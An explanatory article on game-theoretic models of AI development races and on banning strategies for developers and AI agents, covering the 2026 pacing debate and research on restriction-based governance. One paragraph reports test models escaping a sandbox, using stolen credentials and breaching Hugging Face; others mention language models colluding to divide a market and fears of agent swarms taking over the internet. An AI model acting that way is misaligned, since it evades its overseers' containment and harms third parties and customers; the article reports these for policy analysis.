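# Prohibited strategies in competition between AI developers and AI agents, and how they are enforced

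## Strategies, races and rules: the background

A prohibition, or ban, is a rule that removes a strategy from those competitors may use, or penalises its use. Most organised competition has some. For example, shops may not agree on prices, and cyclists may not take certain drugs. In 2026 company heads, legislators and researchers began to argue seriously about which prohibitions should apply to artificial intelligence. Some proposals concern the companies and states that build AI models, and would limit, for example, how fast they may make those models more capable. Others concern AI systems that trade, bid and negotiate for their users. Supporters of both kinds hope that competition will continue but do less harm. Whether a given ban would have that effect depends on how competitors respond, which researchers usually analyse with game theory.

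### A game between two developers

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result for each participant depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A strategy is a participant's plan for what to do in each situation it may face. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a participant, all things considered.

Suppose two companies, A and B, build AI models. Each must choose between two strategies without knowing the other's choice. "Safe" means testing every model thoroughly and releasing it only after engineers have fixed the faults they find. "Fast" means skipping most of that. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

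| | B plays safe | B plays fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A plays fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are invented. If both companies are safe, they share the market and run little risk, so each gets 3. If only one goes fast, it takes most of the customers and investors and gets 4, even after a deduction for the danger. Its careful rival falls behind, still faces the danger, and gets 0. If both go fast, neither gains ground and both risk a serious accident, so each gets 1.

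If B plays safe, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by playing safe. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by playing safe. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. So both go fast and get 1 each, although both would prefer the cell where each gets 3. The fast–fast cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. The safe–safe cell is not, because either company could move from 3 to 4 by switching to fast. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma. A promise does not solve it, because even if A promises to play safe and B believes it, B still does better by going fast.

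This is the simplest model of a race, a competition in which the advantage of being ahead is so large that competitors give up safety for speed. Only the order of the four payoffs matters, and the real order may differ from the one in the table. If lawsuits and lost customers cut the payoff for going fast alone from 4 to 2, safe–safe becomes a Nash equilibrium. Fast–fast remains one too, because a company that switched to safe on its own would still drop from 1 to 0. Neither company would then want to go fast against a safe rival, but both may still go fast only because each doubts that the other will be safe.

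### Developers and agents

A developer is a company or state that builds AI models, and an agent is an AI system that acts on its own in a market, game or other shared setting. Only a handful of developers work on frontier models, the most capable of the day, and a court can fine any of them. Agents may number in the thousands and act within seconds. They usually own nothing that a court could take, so a penalty has to fall on whoever runs them or be built into their design.

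A law might forbid developers from handing the whole job of building the next model to the current one. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, proposed "speed limits" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build improved versions of themselves. A law might also forbid building a model above a set level of capability before an agreed time. Such a ban would be close to "pacing", which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a specified level come into being within a jurisdiction.

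The standard example of a prohibited strategy for agents is dividing up a market. Two selling agents could each keep to their own group of customers and never undercut the other, which is collusion whether or not a human asked for it. A less obvious candidate for prohibition requires no cooperation. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a market in which one firm has an algorithm that changes prices faster than its rival can and partly commits the firm to a pricing rule over several periods. The rival pursues only its own short-run profit and cannot collude. Equilibrium prices are still substantially higher, because the algorithmic firm can choose a rule that makes a high price the rival's best response. A ban on agreements between sellers would not cover this strategy, so a rule-maker who wanted to stop it would have to forbid something else, perhaps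 the speed or the commitment.

### What a prohibition consists of

A rule-maker can make an act impossible, which researchers on multi-agent systems call regimentation, or leave it possible but detect and punish it, which they call enforcement. Limiting a truck's engine so that it cannot go above 90 kilometres an hour is regimentation, while using speed cameras and fines is enforcement. In the table above, regimentation removes the fast row and the fast column, leaving only the 3, 3 cell. Enforcement keeps all four cells but lowers the payoffs for going fast. A fine of 2 on every fast company would reduce the 4 to 2 and the 1 to −1, so playing safe would have the higher payoff whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half the cases, the average fine would be 1, and going fast would have the same average payoff as playing safe.

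Both approaches have been suggested for developers. In an interview for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested that governments could hold AI companies responsible for the risks their technology creates, or limit their access to electricity, water and the other resources that data centres need. Holding companies responsible is enforcement, while limiting their resources is close to regimentation, because a company without enough electricity to run a large data centre cannot train a large model there.

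Regimentation works only if the barrier holds, so someone has to monitor the barrier as well. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had broken out of a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown vulnerability, used stolen credentials and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

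Enforcing a prohibition requires four things: a definition of which acts count as breaches, monitoring to detect them, a penalty to deter them, and adjudication to decide whether a particular act was a breach and what should follow. For a speed limit, these are the posted limit, the camera, the fine and the traffic court. All four are harder to provide for AI, as events in 2026 showed.

### How the question became practical in 2026

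On 28 July, shortly after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day or so and later reached 1,386. Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist of OpenAI), Shane Legg (a co-founder of Google DeepMind) and Shengjia Zhao (chief scientist of Meta AI) all signed. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is the same reasoning as in the table.

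The signatories wanted Washington to back work across countries on the technology and institutions that pacing automated AI development would require. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, and did not want a pause, meaning a complete, temporary stop. Experts told Nolan that the developers want government involvement because a company that slows down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, whereas a neutral body could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the developer Safe Superintelligence and another signatory, warned in his comment on the statement that a bad implementation could make things worse.

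Amodei (2026) went further on Saturday 12 September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face incident had also persuaded him that a similar swarm of more capable agents could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that developers should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had, but he did not call for a halt to training. He said the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about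 the dangers from them. He now thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help that would include a narrow antitrust waiver. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. As Huamani and Chan describe, Amodei ranked the possible agreements with these governments from most to least feasible: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing of models before release; a speed limit on recursive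 self-improvement; and a general pacing of AI development, or even a pause. He defended the speed limit by comparing it to Cold War caps on missiles, which limited the possible destruction and left each side its deterrent.

The replies to the essay came within nine hours, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists them in order. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed at 12:30 that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote in the evening that the direction was correct and the details needed work.

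They proposed different arrangements. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too and welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements, but saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He said progress would remain rapid, though slower than it could be, because safety measures "have significant costs". Musk had suggested in the summer that competitors should get a week or two to examine one another's new models, since they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. Hassabis had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and expected that industry would need to fund it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) presents these positions alongside those of the opponents.

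Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, answered that each company should ensure the safety of its own technology. He wrote that companies already face "significant liability" for harm and so have every incentive to train at a safe pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers train on, said that market forces were enough and that no new laws were necessary. In the table's terms, both men deny that going fast alone is worth a 4. There is some support for their view. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, although no rival was bound to do the same. But that pause was short and partial, and it followed an accident. Altman's remark about costs is evidence against their view, as is the signature of Zuckerberg's own chief scientist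 on a statement about competitive pressure. Even if liability lowers the 4 to a 2, two developers who distrust each other can still both go fast.

Another objection is that a rule would not bind every competitor. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in August that a regulator would create queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. He also called Amodei's approach regulatory capture, the use of regulation to shut out smaller rivals. On the night of 12 September, Berkowitz reports, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In effect, he was asking them to choose the safe row while others stayed fast. Trump made a similar argument about China the next day. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he told reporters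 that "whoever wins AI wins" and that people were raising fears of things that would not happen.

Amodei partly accepts the point about China. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. On this reasoning, a lead of eight months could allow at most eight months of delay. Lifland and colleagues think the limit is less rigid, because Chinese developers learn partly from American ones. If American companies slow down, their Chinese rivals have less advanced algorithms to steal and weaker models whose outputs they can use to train their own (distillation). How much this helps depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

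Some critics accept the need to slow down but doubt the means. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators whom a company invites in voluntarily provide monitoring but no penalty. By November Anthropic had begun to work with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, included similar steps. Amodei now proposed legislation that would require risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, alongside the speed limits and pacing.

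A law on pacing would need a definition, and none had been agreed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what pacing would involve, so opponents attacked things its supporters did not want and supporters claimed benefits that might never arrive. One popular proposal relies on safety cases, which are arguments that a particular model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has met their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that this rule protects only at the point of deployment, although thieves could steal a dangerous discovery from a company that never deployed anything. The rule may also slow development too late. His deeper worry is that no one yet knows, even in theory, how to make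 a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and Westover expects that companies would continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval.

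## How banning an option changes what competitors do

In the two-developer game above, a ban on going fast left each company with only one option, which determined the result. Most competitors have more than two options, so after a ban they choose again among those that remain. Sometimes they all prefer the new outcome to the old one.

The best-known case is a road network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Drivers choose between two routes, a and c, each combining a slow road that never clogs with a quick road that clogs in heavy traffic. Opening a link between the routes creates a third, b, which joins the two quick roads. Route b is the best choice for each driver whatever the others do, so everyone takes it. Both quick roads clog, and everyone arrives later than if the link had stayed closed.

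*Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* (Oesterle and Sharon, 2022) describes a two-player game in which both players choose option b and get a payoff of 1 each. If a rule-maker forbids b, one player chooses a, the other chooses c, and each gets 2.

They call the set of actions that remain allowed a restriction, R. The restricted game has the same players and payoffs as the original, but everyone must choose from R. To rate a restriction, they add up the players' payoffs in each Nash equilibrium of the restricted game and take the lowest total:

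S(R) = the minimum of u(x) over all Nash equilibria x of the restricted game,

where u(x) is the sum of the payoffs. They call S(R) the minimum equilibrium social utility, and "guaranteed welfare" will do for short. They use the lowest total because a rule-maker cannot choose which equilibrium the players will reach. In the Braess game, the ban on b raises guaranteed welfare from 2 to 4.

### A cap that helps sellers and hurts buyers

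The second example is the Cournot game, a standard economic model from 1838. Two firms decide at the same time how much to produce, q1 and q2. The price is 120 − q1 − q2, and each unit costs 12 to make, so firm 1's profit is q1 × (108 − q1 − q2). For any given q2, this profit is highest at q1 = 54 − q2/2. Likewise, firm 2's profit is highest at q2 = 54 − q1/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 36 units. The price is then 48, and each firm makes a profit of 36 per unit, or 1,296 in total.

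Now suppose that neither firm may produce more than 27. A firm whose rival produces 27 would like to produce 40.5, so both produce the full 27. The price rises to 66 and each firm earns 27 × 54 = 1,458.

Oesterle and Sharon count only the firms' profits as welfare. By that measure the cap raises welfare by 12.5%, but it leaves buyers worse off. Buyers' benefit, the consumer surplus, is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. With this price formula, it equals half the square of total output.

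| | No cap | Cap of 27 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 72 | 54 |
| Price | 48 | 66 |
| Profit of each firm | 1,296 | 1,458 |
| Consumer surplus | 2,592 | 1,458 |
| Total surplus (both profits plus consumer surplus) | 5,184 | 4,374 |

The firms together gain 324 and the buyers lose 1,134. A monopolist would also choose a total output of 54, so the cap affects customers in the same way as a cartel quota. Antitrust law usually forbids firms to agree on such limits. In experiments, language models have reached similar results by dividing a Cournot market between them.

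A rule-maker who also counted buyers' welfare would ban low output instead. If each firm had to produce at least 54, the price would fall to 12, the firms would earn no profit, and total surplus would rise to 5,832. Whether the cap of 27 is a good rule therefore depends on whose welfare counts. The same is true of a limit on AI development. It might spare developers a costly race and protect the public from some accidents, but also make customers wait longer for better models.

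### Which bans work

A ban can raise guaranteed welfare, which is the lowest total welfare in any equilibrium, only if it removes every equilibrium with that total. An equilibrium survives a ban on actions that nobody uses in it, because the ban only removes switches that no player wanted to make. If that equilibrium had the lowest total before the ban, guaranteed welfare cannot rise.

A game from Oesterle's doctoral thesis, Oesterle (2024), *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates this well:

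| | B plays a | B plays b | B plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays b** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 6 |
| **A plays c** | 0, 0 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

There are two equilibria: a–a, with a total of 2, and c–c, with a total of 8. A ban on b leaves both in place. A ban on c leaves a–a in place and replaces c–c with b–b, which has a total of only 4. Only a ban on a removes the worst equilibrium, and it guarantees 8. (Oesterle uses the game to show that a ban on c can halve welfare, which is right for players who start at c–c. But the thesis lists c–c as the only equilibrium and concludes that no ban helps, which overlooks a–a.)

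In the Cournot game, the exact limits of a ban can matter a great deal. Oesterle and Sharon find that a full cap is unnecessary because forbidding outputs between 27 and 54 is enough. If the rival produces 27, a firm earns 1,458 whether it produces 27 (27 × 54) or 54 (54 × 27), so it has no reason to switch to 54.

If the rule-maker stops the band at 50 instead, jumping to 50 earns 50 × 31 = 1,550, so one firm does it. The other firm can do no better than stay at 27, where it earns 837. Together they make 2,387, which is less than the 2,592 they made with no ban.

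A ban may also leave no stable outcome. If rock–paper–scissors had a fourth move that scored more than a win whatever the other player chose, both players would choose it. Banning that move would restore the ordinary game, where for any pair of moves at least one player could have done better with a different move, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random.

Since the effects are so hard to guess, Oesterle and Sharon wrote a search algorithm, SOAR (Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor), for games in which an action is a single number, such as a quantity. It works as follows:

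1. Start with the full range of actions. Find its worst equilibrium, record the total payoff as the best so far, and put the range on a waiting list.
2. Take the next restriction from the list and note which actions the players use in its worst equilibrium.
3. For each of those actions, make a smaller restriction by cutting out a narrow interval around it.
4. Find the worst equilibrium of each new restriction. If its total beats the record, it becomes the new record. Put the restriction on the list unless it is empty or has come up before.
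5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty. The record holder is the answer.

In the Cournot game, the algorithm first tries banning a narrow interval of quantities around 36. It never tries a ban that leaves the worst equilibrium intact, which avoids most of the computation. Oesterle and Sharon prove that the algorithm finds the best restriction if the intervals are narrow enough, if every restricted game has an equilibrium in which no player chooses at random, and if there is a method for finding the worst such equilibrium.

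The algorithm was tested on Cournot markets of many sizes. The bans it found forbade about 25% of the range of possible quantities and raised profits by about 12.5%, as the theory predicts. The number of equilibria it computed grew with the square of the range's size, although growth is exponential in the worst case. Its main weakness is that it requires every player's payoffs in advance, which regulators rarely know.

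### From robot traffic laws to learned rules

Computer scientists had this idea long before SOAR. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. They proposed "social laws", such as keeping to the right, which every programmer obeys and expects the others to obey. This was a middle ground between having a single programmer plan every robot's movements and having the robots negotiate whenever two of them met.

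The first traffic law makes all robots follow one fixed loop that snakes through the grid. It prevents every collision, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach a nearby square. The second law requires robots that can see their immediate neighbours and a grid that is large compared with the number of robots. It sets up one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. On an n-by-n grid, a trip that would take n steps if the grid were empty then takes roughly 3n at most.

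A stricter law makes the robots more predictable to each other but leaves each one fewer ways to reach its goal. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a law with the right balance is NP-complete in general, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Where several laws would work, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes choosing between them by minimality and simplicity.

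All this assumed that the robots would obey. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) includes the objection that an agent might do better by breaking the law while everyone else keeps it. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (1998), Tennenholtz responded by asking when disobedience is irrational. He assumed cautious players, who judge each action by the worst result it could bring. A law is stable only if such a player cannot do better by breaking it while the other player obeys, and some games have no stable law.

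The Cournot cap fails this test. If one firm keeps to the cap of 27, the other can produce 40.5 and earn about 1,640 instead of 1,458. The cap therefore needs either a physical barrier or an expected penalty of more than 182.

*Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, a later paper by Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train a governing program that decided at each step which actions to forbid. The program could observe what the agents did but had no access to their goals or code. It achieved the system's objective better than either leaving the agents alone or dictating every action. The agents could not break the rules, so the study did not test enforcement.

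Oesterle's thesis applies the method to Braess's road network. Simulated drivers always took the quickest open route, while a learning program decided which roads to close. It learned to close the link, after which traffic split about evenly between the two outer routes. The average trip fell from about 17 time units to 15, the best possible for that network.

In a larger network that combines two such structures, the best closure depends on where people are going. Closing one road cuts the first group's trip from 17 to 15 but lengthens the second group's from 25 to 26. Also closing a second road shortens the second group's trip to 24 but lengthens the first group's to 18. The right ban can therefore change as people's destinations do. But Oesterle points out that frequent revision has a drawback. The agents need time to adapt after each change, so the rule-maker learns the true effect of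 its rules only slowly.

### Bans, fines and rewards

Mathematically, a ban is a fine so large that no one would choose to pay it. A smaller fine is more flexible, but its effect depends on how much each competitor cares about money. Oesterle compared road closures with tolls that rise with congestion. On a random network, both cut travel times by about 3%. On a family of networks built around Braess's example, closures did better than tolls by a few percentage points. Drivers who cared a lot about money and drivers who cared little had nearly the same travel times with closures, but markedly different ones with tolls. The comparison somewhat favours closures, because Oesterle chose networks in which closing a road was known to help.

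A promised reward can change what competitors do without ever being paid. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two parties whose negotiating agents need to use the same format, either free language or structured messages. The parties prefer different formats, but a mismatch is worst for both. A platform promises a large bonus to any party that uses free language while the other does not. Free language is then the best choice for each party, whatever the other does, so both use it and the platform never pays. This works only if both parties believe that the platform would pay. A ban on structured messages would have the same result without the promise.

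In a position paper, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that someone should steer people's choice of AI agents as well as the agents' later behaviour. In one invented example, two parties bargain over a contract, and one gives its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Each party ends up with a payoff of 3.90. If the platform forbids the tool, the party that loses it gets slightly less, 3.85, while the other gets 4.62. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a rule-maker who finds this unfair could consider only rules that leave nobody worse off.

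Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from bargaining games between 13 real language models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised total welfare by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded the old Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, there was a second equilibrium that was worse than having no ban. Vouchers for parties that followed the platform's recommendations raised welfare more, by about 30%, but they were more expensive than the ban, with an expected cost of a tenth of the original welfare. They concede that bans are practical only where a platform controls access to the models or tools, and that bans can stifle innovation or encourage people to get around them.

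All the bans discussed so far apply equally to everyone. In the Braess game, a rule-maker could raise the total payoff from 4 to 5 by allowing one player only a and the other only b. But the player confined to a could get no more than 1, leaving at least 4 for the other. A rule-maker who can tailor rules this finely can also prescribe every move, which ends the competition. Identical rules avoid both problems, but they are unlikely to be enough where the best outcome requires competitors to do different things.

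### When a new option changes the rules

If removing an option can help everyone, adding one can do harm. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studied what happens when a new AI model becomes available. It used the same collection of games, which contains 587,000 decisions by the 13 models in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. In the analysis, two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to act for them. A regulator sets the market's rules, such as how many rounds the agents may bargain and what they know about each other, by picking those whose equilibria score highest on either fairness or efficiency. The researchers then added one more model to the available set, recalculated everything, and repeated this for more than 50,000 combinations.

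In the main example from Shapira and colleagues, four models are available and the regulator wants fairness. Alice gets 0.49, Bob gets 0.50, and the fairness score is a perfect 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the old rules she would use it, and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which each side knows how patient the other is, and fairness is 0.990. Neither side uses the new model under these rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. Alice gains from a model that nobody uses, because the regulator has to guard against its use. Bob's 0.46 is still more than the 0.40 he would have got with the new model under the old rules.

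Many model releases helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of these cases, the regulator had changed the rules and neither side used the new model. After 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best available.

The effect became more common when the regulator could ban one model, even though banning the fifth model in the example would restore the original outcome. Its share of the cases with a winner and a loser rose from 25.0% to 40.6% for bargaining with a fairness goal, and from 18.3% to 35.7% for persuasion with an efficiency goal. A regulator with more combinations of rules and bans to choose from is more likely to change its choice after a release, and the new choice may favour one side. The share fell once the regulator could ban many models.

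The harm a ban can cause is a weaker argument against bans than it may seem. For any given set of models, the power to ban cannot lower the regulator's own score, because the regulator can always ban nothing. The harm falls on whichever side loses from the rule change, and a regulator could include that side's losses in its goal.

The study also covers only simulated games between two parties, with a regulator that can predict every equilibrium. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are far more capable. The analysis doesn't include a developer's decision to release a model, so it shows how often a release could shift the rules in someone's favour, but not how often anyone would release a model for that purpose.

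## Models of the AI race and of rules that slow it

The two-developer table near the beginning used invented payoffs. Formal models of the AI race derive the payoffs from other quantities, such as how much speed a developer gains by skipping safety work and how likely a disaster becomes as a result. Researchers can then calculate when developers would restrain themselves, when they would need a rule, and when a rule would do harm.

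### Teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. If µ is large, capability matters more to winning than lowering safety does.

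A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team also adds a risk of x in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1, so safety tends to fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases.

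Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

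Information adds danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. There are exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Extra teams can lower the risk slightly if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

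A binding safety rule could help every team in this model. With five ignorant teams and full enmity, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has an average payoff of 0.08. If a rule forced all five to full safety, each would still win a fifth of the time, but the average payoff would rise to 0.2. No team can achieve this alone, because the teams choose once, at the same time, and cannot respond to a rival that chooses less safety.

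### When unsafe development spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds. Two teams each need W steps to reach a prize B. A safe team pays a cost and completes one step per round. An unsafe team pays nothing and completes s steps per round, where s > 1. Teams that finish together split the prize. A team that is unsafe throughout has a disaster with probability p and then loses everything it has earned. Teams in a large population tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. Evolutionary game theory usually represents learning this way.

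Teams also earn some market income in each round, but if the prize is large and near, that income hardly matters. The average payoffs per round, in units of B/W, are then simple:

- Two safe teams get 1/2 each.
- Two unsafe teams finish s times sooner and keep their share with probability 1 − p, so each gets (1 − p)s/2.
- An unsafe team facing a safe one gets (1 − p)s, and the safe one gets nothing.

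Teams do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s.

Which conduct spreads is a separate question. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a team meets each kind equally often. A safe team gets 1/2 against a safe team and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets (1 − p)s against a safe team and (1 − p)s/2 against an unsafe one. Safe conduct has the advantage only if 1/2 exceeds the unsafe team's total of 3(1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

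Between the two limits lies what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where all teams would be better off safe but unsafe conduct spreads. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from a disaster risk of 0.33 to one of 0.78. At a risk of 0.6, the payoffs are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe team** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe team** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

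This is a prisoner's dilemma again. Once the risk passes 0.67, a team no longer gains by being unsafe against a safe rival, so mutual safety becomes a Nash equilibrium. Unsafe conduct still spreads until the risk reaches 0.78, because a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. With five teams, this upper limit rises to 0.94, because it is more likely that at least one team is unsafe and wins.

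When the probability of disaster, p, is below 0.33, the race is in the "innovation zone", where regulation would lower welfare. But welfare here means the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the public. If a disaster also harmed the public by an amount equal to the prize, an unsafe race would be worth 1 − 2p of the prize instead of 1 − p, and the innovation zone would end at 0.17 instead of 0.33. If the public were expected to suffer far more than developers gain, the zone would almost disappear.

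The advice also depends on the length of the race. If the prize is very distant, teams rely on their market income, so inspections have a real effect because a team caught by inspectors loses that round's income. The dilemma can then be reversed, with developers more cautious than is good for their joint payoff. In that case, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk.

### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

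In a short race, losing one round's income does not deter unsafe behavior, because the prize is much larger. Retaliating in kind does not help either, because a team that starts out safe and then copies its rival falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) therefore studied sanctions that slow the offender down in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. A safe team can give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. If the sanction stops the rival completely, safe conduct gains the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target. Weaker sanctions give safe conduct the advantage in only part of the zone.

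Sanctions that slow an unsafe team a lot, and the team imposing them only a little, also suppress unsafe development in the innovation zone, which Han and colleagues count as over-regulation. Rewards, in which a safe team gives up some speed to make another safe team faster, do not have this side effect, but they usually reduce unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone less than sanctions do. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the better choice while the risk is unknown, and sanctions once it is known to be high.

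Another way to handle an unknown risk is to punish only teams that break a promise to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams can offer a safety pledge beforehand. The pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and either the other team or an outside institution can then slow down a team that breaks it. In the main version of the model, a team willing to pledge develops AI unsafely if its rival refuses.

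The payoffs above show why this can work. At a risk of 0.6, two teams that keep their pledge get 0.5 each, while a team that refuses ends up in an unsafe race worth 0.3. At a risk of 0.2, an unsafe race is worth 0.6, so teams refuse to pledge and nobody punishes them. No regulator needs to know the risk. But pledges have the same weakness as the idea of an innovation zone, because teams will refuse them whenever racing benefits them, even if other people bear the harm.

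### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether profit-seeking firms can slow down to a safe pace without the government, a question raised by Amodei's September essay. They model two firms in continuous time.

- At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of all its past progress.
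- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.
- While the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster happens if none has happened yet. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.
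- A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress makes it shrink at a smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Pacing means both firms move along the threshold at speed g. To compare it with racing, suppose both firms start on the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. An income that starts at 1 and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today, and a hazard reduces the value of future income just as extra discounting would.

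If both firms pace, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard, so each firm is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at α − β under a hazard of λ, so each is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which simplifies to

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

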